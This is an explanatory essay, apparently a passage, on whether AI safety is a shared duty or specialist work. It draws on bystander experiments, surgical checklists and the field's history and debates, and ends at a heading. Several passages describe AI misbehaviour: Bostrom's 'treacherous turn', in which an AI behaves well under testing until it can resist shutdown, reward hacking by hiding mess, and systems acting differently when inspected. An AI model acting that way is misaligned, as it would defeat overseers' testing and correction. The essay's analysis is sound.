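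Real people do better than the model predicts, at least in large groups. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people played the game once. Everyone in a group gained 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. The model predicts that groups of 15 or more will fail about half the time at the lower cost and nearly 80% of the time at the higher one. All 16 groups of that size had a volunteer, but groups of three failed 33% of the time at the lower cost and 59% at the higher. In an earlier experiment that Kopányi-Peuker reviews, groups of up to 12 played 20 rounds. Larger groups were again more likely to have a volunteer, although each member was less likely to volunteer.

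However, the large groups wasted money. In one group of 103 people, about a fifth paid 5 euros each for something a single volunteer could have provided. Everyone in the experiment also had to choose whether to volunteer, whereas in a hospital or an AI company, someone first has to notice that there is a decision to make.

### When one good effort is enough, and when one bad one is too many

Diekmann's game covers tasks that one person can complete, but many safety tasks need more than one person. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) sets out three cases using the example of a city that needs a wall.

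In the first case, safety depends on total effort, so the wall's strength comes from the builders' combined work. Suppose one of two builders gains more from safety, relative to the burden of an hour's work, than the other. That builder keeps working until another hour is no longer worth it. By then the other builder, for whom an hour was always worth less, has no reason to start. The first builder does all the work and the second free-rides, benefiting from a shared good without contributing to it. The wall also ends up weaker than it should be, because the builder who does the work ignores how much the other benefits from it.

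In the weakest-link case, the enemy attacks wherever the wall is lowest, so making one stretch higher than the rest adds no protection. Each builder therefore only matches the least motivated one. No one can free-ride on another's work, but everyone can still do too little. Having no wall is also a stable outcome, because one builder working alone cannot protect the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes a similar distinction between goods that some people enjoy without contributing and goods that never get produced.

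In the best-effort case, there are several walls, and only the highest one matters. The party with the most to gain relative to its costs builds that wall, and the others free-ride. This is partly sensible, because a second, lower wall would be wasted. But the builder still builds the wall too low, for the same reason as in the first case.

Varian was writing about computer systems in general, but the cases help to show why AI safety might need specialists for some work and shared duties for other work. A research breakthrough resembles the best-effort case. If one team finds a reliable way to tell when a model is behaving well only because it is being tested, every developer can use the method, and ten weaker attempts would not achieve the same result. This is a reason to concentrate money and talent in a few places. It is also a reason for public funding, because whoever makes the discovery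 receives only part of the benefit.

Careless deployment resembles the weakest-link case when one party's mistake can harm everyone. Suppose several companies each have a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. If one of them releases it without safeguards, the others' precautions no longer protect the public. Adding companies makes this worse. Varian shows that if the cost of effort varies between parties, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as the group grows, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone for whom taking care is very expensive. A total-effort system becomes more reliable under the same conditions.

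Many real systems mix the cases. With a hospital's triage assistant, the developer, the hospital and sometimes a nurse each have a chance to stop a dangerous answer, and only one of them needs to succeed. This is closer to best effort, and each of them is tempted to rely on the other two.

The best way to assign liability also depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Where total effort matters, Varian would make the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply pay for the others' losses, however careful it had been. This fails in the weakest-link case, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to take care, and its carelessness alone can bring the system down. He recommends setting a standard of care for each party and charging those who fall below it.

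Who acts first also matters. When safety depends on the weakest link, it helps if each party can see what the previous one did, because the first can choose a higher standard knowing that the next will match it. When safety depends on total effort, the first party may do nothing and leave the work to the second. AI developers usually act before hospitals do, so a developer might release a poorly protected assistant, expecting hospitals to add their own checks.

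### Many hands

Diffusion of responsibility affects people while they are deciding whether to act. A related difficulty arises after harm occurs, when others try to work out who is to blame. Thompson (1980) called it "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

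Thompson argued that the usual responses, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. A hospital's chief executive may have had no way of knowing what its AI assistant told asthma patients. Blaming "the hospital" treats a nurse who objected in the same way as the manager who ignored the objection. Thompson preferred to examine each person's part, and in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he argued that this is more feasible in organisations than people assume. Someone is responsible if their action or failure to act helped to cause the outcome, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Several people can meet that test for the same harm, so adding more people does not automatically reduce each person's share.

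The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996, listing it as the first of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable, the practice of blaming the computer as if it were a person who could be at fault, and companies' ability to own software without being liable for what it did. Nissenbaum returned to the problem with Cooper, Laufer and other colleagues (2022), this time for machine learning.

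All four could arise after the triage assistant's asthma answer. The developer and the hospital could blame each other. The developer could add that every language model makes mistakes, the hospital could tell the patient that "the AI got it wrong", and the contract between them could protect the developer from paying. Each statement might be true, and the patient would still have nobody to hold to account.

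One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Many people helped build, sell and operate it. Fritz Hager, a physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, took it upon himself to trace the fault.

Weak accountability after an accident may also make people less careful beforehand. Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share the potential blame for doing nothing as well as the duty to help, so each has less to fear from not helping. Their experiment did not test the effect of shared blame separately.

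### Checklists in the operating theatre

A surgical team shares the duty to confirm that they have the right patient, give antibiotics on time and leave no sponge inside. Between 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania, introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). Team members went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. Before the first cut, they also gave their names and roles, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raised any concerns.

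Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 patients before hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Each hospital had a local leader for the project, and hospital administrators had to support the work.

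The trial was not randomised, so other changes might explain some of the improvement. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though teams completed all six basic safety steps the researchers tracked for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist. Better communication might explain that drop, but so might something unrelated to the checklist.

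A larger study was less encouraging. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Yet hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

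Perhaps staff were ticking boxes without doing the checks. The Hospitalist expressed this doubt in the title of an article, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only among those patients. Even that comparison is unreliable, because teams may have skipped items in the most urgent cases. Ontario did not require team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of programme to introduce the checklist, so a lack of preparation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

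The first trial may also have led people to expect too much. Much of the drop in deaths came from hospitals in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, which were more like Ontario's, the rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that was not statistically significant.

Later research remains mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (2016) reviewed 25 studies and found that the checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024), another review, includes a large Scottish study in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar trend among patients who did not have surgery. Scotland had introduced the checklist as part of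 a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may have contributed to the fall. The checklist might also work better with that kind of support than as a form that hospitals must report on.

### Named owners, visible tasks and the power to stop work

The case for naming an owner is the strongest of the three. It removes the coordination problem in Diekmann's game, and every student who thought nobody else could hear the seizure eventually went for help. But the model's 0% failure rate assumes that the owner suffers if the task goes undone, which is often false. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave people 10 dollars each and asked who would give up a small sum to help a group member who had received nothing. When only one person could help, and could do so anonymously, 21% refused at a cost of 1 dollar and 40% at 4 dollars. A hospital manager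 in charge of an AI assistant won't be the one who struggles to breathe, so an owner needs some personal stake in the result. Aviation provides one by making an accountable executive answer for the airline's safety system.

Visible tasks help because people can see what still needs doing and who has done it. Bergstrom and colleagues told some participants that they would announce the names of those who paid to help. The share who wanted to be the one to help, even if others were willing, rose from 22% to 36% when helping cost 1 dollar. At 4 dollars it rose only from 15% to 19%, which could easily be chance. Recognition may therefore do little for expensive duties, such as delaying a product. Ontario's experience also suggests that organisations should choose carefully what to make visible. Its hospitals published how often staff said they had used the checklist, but patients could learn little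 from this about how well staff had done the checks. A hospital that reported how many AI answers its nurses had "reviewed" could make the same mistake.

Direct evidence about the power to stop work is scarcer. Haynes and colleagues required every team to pause before the first cut, which gave a worried nurse a chance to speak. They did not test the pause separately from the rest of the checklist, so nobody knows how many of the lives saved were due to it. The case for this power rests more on what happened at NASA, where engineers had the right to object but had to persuade managers before anything changed. For a nurse who sees an AI assistant telling breathless patients to wait, the equivalent power would be to switch it off for those patients without having to persuade anyone first.

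## AI safety becomes a separate field, 2000 to 2019

The people who founded AI safety as a field worried that researchers were trying to build machines as capable as people while hardly anyone was working out how to make them safe. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls that he put a section called "What if we do succeed?" into the first edition of his AI textbook in the 1990s, because few people in the field seemed to be thinking about it. Over the next two decades, a small group argued that the question needed dedicated researchers. Many people in AI replied that safety was already part of building anything that works.

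### Friendly AI

One of the earliest organisations devoted to the problem was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its co-founder Yudkowsky (2001) argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that AI research aimed to understand intelligence and create a mind that matched or surpassed a human one, but neglected whether that mind would benefit the world. He thought that making the machine more intelligent would not by itself answer that question.

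Yudkowsky argued that an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, in ways that depended on its designers' decisions. A clever enough machine might therefore not be sensible or kind, although people tend to assume it would be. Researchers could then achieve everything their field was aiming for and still produce something hostile or indifferent. The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean a system with benevolent goals that it would keep even as it rewrote and improved itself.

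The institute expected enormous benefits from powerful AI and thought competition would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce, so it was not trying to prevent the technology. The duty of safety therefore fell almost entirely on whoever designed the first such machine. If the designers got its goals wrong, no later user, such as a hospital or a nurse, could be counted on to correct the mistake.

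### Yampolskiy's safety engineers

By the early 2010s there was already a literature on machine ethics, the attempt to make machines reason about right and wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that the size of this literature was misleading. Most of the papers debated which moral code to give a machine, such as Kant's or the utilitarians', and he thought people would never all agree on one. He also argued that a machine that matched human moral behaviour would sometimes behave badly, as humans do. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding", and proposed a new field, "AI Safety Engineering", to work out how to make them.

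One of his examples was a way to use a dangerously intelligent AI while keeping it sealed off from the world. People would ask it only "safe questions", ones they could eventually have answered themselves. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising possible cures for cancer, each of which will take three years to test, and asks the AI which to try first. The answer is a single bit of information, which leaves very little room for a hidden message, and a bad answer would leave the scientist no worse off than an unlucky guess. A panel of trained AI safety engineers would check each question beforehand.

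Yampolskiy also wanted specialist journals and conferences, and review boards that could refuse funding to research that might lead to uncontrolled general AI. He proposed this profession when AI safety research had barely begun.

He did not expect the profession to succeed completely. In an interview with MIRI, he compared safety engineering to product design, where the concern is liability for the product, but said that fully autonomous machines could never be safe and that engineers could at best delay the worst problems. He also thought the first powerful AI might be built in someone's garage, where a review board would have trouble finding it.

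The new field had no agreed method either. Yampolskiy's first proposal focused on confining AI systems and making them obey the law. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox called it misguided to rely on constraining an AI's behaviour, and proposed building systems around what humans value.

### Bostrom and the trouble with testing

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these worries to a much larger audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In its best-known example, people tell an extremely capable AI to make paperclips, and it uses up the planet making them. It does so because its goal leaves out everything else people care about, not out of malice.

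Russell gave a mathematical version, quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016). If a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a hospital rewards a delivery robot only for bringing medicines quickly. The robot also controls how close it passes to patients, and because that distance doesn't affect its reward, it will pass very close to them to save a second. The engineers can add a penalty for near misses, but they may have left out other variables that matter.

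Engineers normally find flaws by testing. Bostrom argued that testing could fail once a machine understood its own situation. While the machine was weak, it would have a reason to behave well, because its developers could switch it off, but it would lose that reason once it was strong enough to resist them. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". If he was right, ordinary research would miss the problem, and each successful test would encourage developers to build a stronger system. Somebody would therefore have to work out how to control such a machine before it existed.

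This argument relied on thought experiments. No AI system in 2014 could have planned anything of the kind, so the danger was hard to study, and people could easily dismiss it.

### An open letter and a cleaning robot

In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter that brought AI safety closer to ordinary AI research. It called for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Quanta Magazine reports that thousands of people signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for funding provided by Elon Musk, one of the signatories. Many researchers had probably wanted to do this work already but lacked the funds, while others were probably drawn to it by the money.

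The list of research priorities that accompanied the letter ranged from the future of jobs to the control of highly intelligent machines. It divided the technical work on robustness into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validity means checking that a system built to that specification behaves as it should. A triage assistant might follow its written rules perfectly and still fail on validity because the rules underrate the danger of asthma. Security means protecting a system against attackers, and control means people's ability to correct it after it starts going wrong.

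Russell wanted proof that a system would keep to human values, and he used a program that had learned to play Atari games to explain why this was difficult. The program tried to raise its score, and Russell thought it would be fairly easy to prove that the program could never change that goal. But a version with a robot arm might reach into the console and alter the part that displays the score. Proving that it never would is much harder, and a researcher trying to raise the program's score has little reason to attempt it.

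He also saw a commercial incentive to get values right, because people would stop buying domestic robots if one found the fridge empty and cooked the family cat for dinner. This is a fair argument for leaving some safety work to ordinary companies, but it holds only if customers find out what went wrong and the early failures are small enough to survive.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers, turned the general worry about AI safety into five problems that people could study on existing systems. Its main example was a cleaning robot.

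- It might knock over a vase because going round would take longer. (Side effects.)
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. (Reward hacking.)
- Its owner cannot check every decision, so it has to learn good behaviour from occasional feedback. (Scalable oversight.)
- While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. (Safe exploration.)
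- Habits that it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office. (Distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use.)

Amodei, Olah and their colleagues accepted that engineers could deal with many such failures case by case, but argued that this would stop being enough as systems became more autonomous, and that the field needed general methods. Their claim was more modest than Bostrom's and much easier for machine-learning researchers to accept. Several of them worked at Google or OpenAI, so the companies building the technology already employed people interested in AI safety.

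In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute describes the adoption of the term "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make work on human extinction respectable by grouping it with problems such as preventing self-driving car crashes. The effort partly worked, but it meant that people who called themselves AI safety researchers did not necessarily work on extinction. Researchers in AI ethics, who studied fairness and accountability, remained largely separate.

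### "Building bridges"

Russell has suggested that the name "AI safety" should eventually be unnecessary. In civil engineering, he has said, "we don't call it 'building bridges that don't fall down'". People just call it building bridges, because a bridge is expected to stay up. By the same reasoning, AI should mean building systems that do what people want.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig, joined Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2014, according to the introduction to a *Science* interview, *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015).

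His comparison soon circulated without his name. Wiblin and Harris (2019) open *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, the written version of their podcast interview, by remarking that nobody leaves a bridge's safety to a few "bridge not falling down engineers". In the interview, Robert Wiblin, not Kohli, brings up the analogy and says he can't remember who gave it to him. Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, agrees with it.

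Kohli objected to the idea that safety is a tax on the real work, and compared safety to a seat belt. Someone who drives one kilometre without a belt will almost certainly arrive unharmed, but someone who wants to drive round the world should wear one. If the chance of a serious crash is one in 100,000 for each kilometre, the chance over 40,000 kilometres is about 33%. Small risks also add up when a model answers millions of questions, so a company that wants to use it widely needs safety for its own purposes.

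He also thought that safety could not be cleanly separated from the rest of machine learning. The field's central problem is generalisation, whether a system that has learned from examples will behave as intended in new cases. A program that recognises pictures with high accuracy might call a school bus an ostrich after someone changes the picture slightly. Preventing this makes the program both safer and better at its job. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, by Bensinger, reproduces an extract in which Wiblin summarises Kohli as holding that such problems need some attention from everyone in the field.

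Yet Kohli led a team for safe and robust AI, and DeepMind had a second team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could tackle any kind of problem. His description of his team's methods shows why the work needed specialists. Ordinary testers give a neural network one input at a time and look at the answer. Kohli's researchers wanted to check an infinite number of inputs at once. He compared this to describing the infinitely many points in a room by the four walls, floor and ceiling that enclose them. His team similarly enclosed a set of possible inputs, then worked out what answers the network could give to anything inside. They adapted the technique from specialists who verify conventional software.

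Few of a company's engineers could invent that method, though all of them can care about slightly altered pictures of buses. Kohli also said that AGI safety had some problems of its own, such as finding a language for specifying what you want from a system that can do almost anything. In his view, safety requires specialist knowledge and is also a shared duty, as with infection control.

### LeCun's jet engines

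Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, was much less worried. In a partly joking Facebook post that Muehlhauser reproduced in February 2016, he wrote that a machine could take over the world only through a series of stupid engineering mistakes. He compared this to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off.

Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, replied that hardly anyone was predicting the malevolent machine LeCun argued against. The concern was a machine that pursued an incomplete goal very well. Brakes are also a poor comparison, since car makers have known for more than a century what brakes are for and roughly how to build them, while nobody in 2016 had a reliable equivalent for a machine that might have reasons to avoid being stopped.

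*Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reports LeCun telling journalists in Paris that discussing AI safety now was like discussing turbojet safety in 1930, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Frank Whittle filed a patent for one that January, but none ran until 1937. Careful engineering has since made jets extremely reliable, and LeCun expected the same of AI. He has also dismissed the idea that alignment could be "solved" within four years, because engineers make turbojets, cars and rockets reliable by continual refinement.

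The disagreement is mostly about timing. LeCun and the founders of AI safety both think that powerful machines need safeguards. LeCun expects engineers to see which safeguards are needed as they build. This view makes safety the job of each system's developers and leaves little for a separate field to do in advance. Bostrom thought some dangers would stay hidden until it was too late.

LeCun is right that people can't test an engine that doesn't exist, and much early safety research did concern imagined machines. But aviation's gradual refinement included tens of thousands of accidents. When LeCun repeated the comparison in a later interview with TIME, the magazine added an editor's note about this trial and error. That interview also makes it awkward to cite him against specialists, because he said that imagining how a turbojet might explode takes little skill, but designing a reliable one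 "requires real talent and real expertise".

His reassurance also depended on a forecast that better designs would almost completely replace large language models within a few years. He made it in Paris, where he agreed that the models of the day were unsafe. More than three years later, the leading systems are still large language models. By his own account, then, people are using the unsafe kind of AI, and the argument that safety work can wait for a better design is much weaker.

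### What keeps bridges up

Russell's comparison supports the claim that researchers who aim only to raise a system's test scores are leaving out part of their job. Few people on either side would deny this.

Bridge building has plenty of safety specialists. Structural engineering is a specialism concerned largely with keeping structures standing. US states license engineers, and a licensed engineer has to approve the design of a public bridge. Detailed codes set the loads a bridge must carry. For the most complex bridges on Britain's major roads, a separate organisation has to check the design. People don't talk about "bridge safety" because the knowledge and the checks have become part of the profession, so the absence of the term doesn't show that AI needs no safety specialists.

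Even so, good intentions and ordinary competence have sometimes fallen short. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour. Its designer was among the leading bridge engineers in the country, and safety was part of the design from the start. He had allowed for the steady push of the wind, but not for the way a light, flexible deck could twist and draw more energy from the wind as it moved. Knowledge of this effect was not yet part of bridge building. Engineers later began testing models of long suspension bridges in wind tunnels, which required people who understood airflow as well as steel.

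In the same remark, Russell similarly called matching AI systems to human wishes a difficult, unsolved problem that had not been part of the research agenda. He was complaining that AI researchers weren't working on it, and he hoped to change what all of them were trying to do. People who quote only the part about bridges make it sound as if he thought the work was already being done. A separate field could help bring about the change he wanted, with its findings passing into ordinary practice as wind-tunnel tests did. It could also slow that change if other researchers took its existence as permission to carry on as before.

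Bridges are also an odd model for the shared-duty view. A driver crossing one has almost no duty except to obey the weight limit. Nearly all of the duty falls on the designer, the builder and the authority that maintains the bridge. By the same comparison, most of the responsibility for the hospital's triage assistant would fall on the developer and the hospital, and almost none on the patient. A bridge also has one known use, like Nerlich's parachute but unlike a language model.

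### What machine-learning researchers wanted

Surveys suggest that support for more safety work grew among AI researchers. In a 2016 survey of people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, 47% said that AI safety should have more priority than it had. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 68% of a similar group said so in September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted in 2019, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. The question was "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?", with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more".

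The two surveys, however, described AI safety differently. The 2016 survey described it as research aimed mainly at reducing risks, beyond what work on making systems more capable would achieve anyway. That is close to the specialist view. The 2019 survey described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which is close to Kohli's account of good machine learning. Someone who thought safety was just sound engineering might reject the first description but support the second. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new definition may explain some of the rise.

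Later surveys make it unlikely that the definition explains all of it. In mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the research group AI Impacts returned to wording much like that of 2016, and 69% of respondents wanted safety to have more priority. In late 2023, 70% did in a survey of 2,778 people. Each survey asked about priority relative to the present, so the steady figure during a period of growth means that researchers kept wanting safety to have more priority than it had.

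The researchers surveyed in 2019 were often concerned with practical problems. They rated preventing failures in critical AI systems and making self-driving cars safe among the most important issues. They gave less weight than the American public did to aligning AI with human values, the problem that had led Yudkowsky and Bostrom to call for new research. Only 15% described themselves as very familiar with AI safety, a category meant for people who had worked on it.

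The question about priority did not specify who should do the extra work. A researcher could answer "much more" and expect a new institute to do it, or expect to change practices in their own laboratory. On another question, which dealt more directly with duty, 59% agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss a project's possible harms before publishing it. Support was higher among those who wanted more priority for safety. Such discussions would give colleagues a chance to object early, though the institution that hoped to publish the work would still be running them.

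## Disputes over what the field includes, 2019 to 2026

By 2019, surveys of machine-learning researchers had defined AI safety in two different ways. Since then, people who study catastrophic risk, AI ethics and safety engineering have argued openly about what the field should cover. Most of them care because the field's boundaries affect funding, advice to governments and which harms developers promise to prevent.

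What counts as AI safety matters in practice because leading developers publish safety frameworks, which state what the company will do if a model becomes capable of something dangerous. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, report that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and that most have no threshold for discrimination. If a hospital's triage assistant gave worse advice to Black patients, most frameworks would not oblige the developer to act, although the law might. Silva and Oduro note two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

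### Forums, careers and money

The people who had worried about powerful AI since the early 2000s had an early claim to the name "AI safety". *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes them as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of the values come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The study is an ethnography, a description of a culture through its everyday practices, and it covers the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

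They illustrate how these fit together with an imagined student who gets reading, a career plan and research from one community. The student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about the future of AI and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers that others have posted on the same forums.

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried helped the community grow by funding many of its organisations through a charitable fund attached to his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community kept its influence. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and politicians in Europe and the United States have turned to it for solutions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* uses the study to warn about monoculture. If most members of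 a small, influential group share a mistake, it may reach policy before anyone inside the group challenges it.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a 2023 survey of 329 people that gives some idea of how people enter the field. Among their four main influences, 25% listed a university group, 20% listed the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, 11% listed Yudkowsky's writing, and 4% listed the forum LessWrong. LessWrong probably mattered more than that figure suggests, because Yudkowsky published much of his work there.

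Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and did not compare it with others, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young field. The community may also be less united than its shared forums and funders suggest. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

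Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. For example, they could easily lose contact with people who had worked on similar problems but called them something else.

### The engineers and the ethicists

Some safety engineers objected that AI researchers had adopted their vocabulary but not their methods. In 2022 Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked on the safety of conventional software, and several OpenAI researchers published a hazard analysis framework for Codex, the company's model for writing code. It covered social and economic harms as well as technical ones, and showed that engineers could apply a method from the missile age to a language model. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*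 (2023), Khlaaf argued that alignment is not the same as safety. If a hospital wanted its triage assistant to keep as many people as possible out of the emergency department, an assistant that did so would be aligned with the hospital's aims but dangerous to patients.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with failures of real AI systems. They concluded that the 2016 paper's vocabulary captured some of what had gone wrong, but that a full explanation also had to include the people and organisations around the system. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had reached a similar conclusion about the space shuttle.

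Researchers in AI ethics had more to lose in these disputes. By 2023, major AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products, and Britain had just committed £100 million to a new AI taskforce. In a *Science* editorial that year, "AI safety on whose terms?", the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science adviser, argued that a purely technical programme could not limit the dangers of advanced AI, present or future. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger gave a similar warning the same year in *A Shrinking Path to Safety*.

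Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the fear behind such criticism the "Distraction Argument": attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. They contrast it with a "Scoping Argument" that engineers make about ethics research, which is that a demand for justice or inclusion may be right but often doesn't specify what to change in a model.

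Some prominent scientists have defended giving priority to catastrophic risks. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues cease to matter. That is true, but to divide a research budget, a funder would also need to know how likely extinction is and how much a given project would reduce that risk.

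A narrow definition can suit companies too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if safety means only preventing future catastrophes, a developer can talk about safety constantly while resisting rules on the products it sells today.

### Systems with aims of their own

The best reply to the engineers is that they developed their methods for machines that don't pursue goals. Unlike a faulty valve, an AI system that pursues a goal might behave better when an inspector is watching and look for a way around a safeguard. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want a much broader field than most safety researchers do, accept that harms from autonomous AI have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

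The concern predates the field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worried about machines that "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Computer security is a partial precedent because its specialists defend systems against clever opponents, but those opponents are normally people outside the system rather than the system itself.

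This reply justifies new methods for systems with goals, but it does much less to justify neglecting established methods for other systems. A triage assistant with no goals of its own can still cause a death by underrating asthma. A developer that cannot predict what its system will do still has to decide who may accept the remaining risk and who can object, and engineers have decades of experience with both decisions.

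### Three definitions of AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety, which they call conceptions, to try to settle what the field should include. Two imaginary projects show how the definitions differ. One measures whether a triage assistant gives Black patients worse advice. The other is a philosophical argument about whether very capable AI systems would seek power.

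| Conception | What makes research count as AI safety | The triage project | The power-seeking argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | It aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Included | Included |
| Catastrophic | It aims to prevent catastrophic harm from future AI | Excluded | Included |
| Engineering | It applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | Included if it uses those methods | Excluded |

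They first show how the field departs in practice from the broad safety conception. The stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. An influential 2021 paper's definition of machine-learning safety emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks". Other researchers, including a group led by Laura Weidinger in 2023, have tried to unite safety and ethics under safety engineering.

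Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which definition of "AI safety" would be best, regardless of what people currently mean by the term. Philosophers call this approach conceptual engineering. They judge a definition by whether it explains why the research that everyone already regards as AI safety belongs together, and whether it helps reduce harm from AI.

They argue that the catastrophic conception fails the test of explanation because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Work on making models resist attacks, for example, has no special connection with catastrophe. Small and large harms can also have the same cause. A language model can write both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. They argue that the engineering conception also fails the test because it leaves out the power-seeking argument, which has been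 central to the field from the start.

To test how well each definition helps reduce harm, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one definition. The community with the broad definition ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and chooses experts by what they know about preventing harm. The other two communities automatically reject some useful projects and experts.

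Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the catastrophic conception also encourages gatekeeping. If two teams run the same experiment on a current model and only one claims that the result will hold for far more powerful systems, only that team's work counts as AI safety under this conception. The researchers most likely to make that claim are those who already accept the catastrophic view.

They conclude that the safety conception is best on both tests. On that basis, they recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, that funders support safety work that doesn't mention catastrophe, and that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

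Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is broad, but it excludes work on whether a company's power is legitimate. They also say that accountability mainly serves justice for people harmed by AI, although it can also help prevent harm. On their account, studying how to prevent the next bad asthma answer is part of AI safety, but studying what the hospital owes the patient who received the last one mostly falls outside it.

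### Does ranking work "on its merits" settle the matter?

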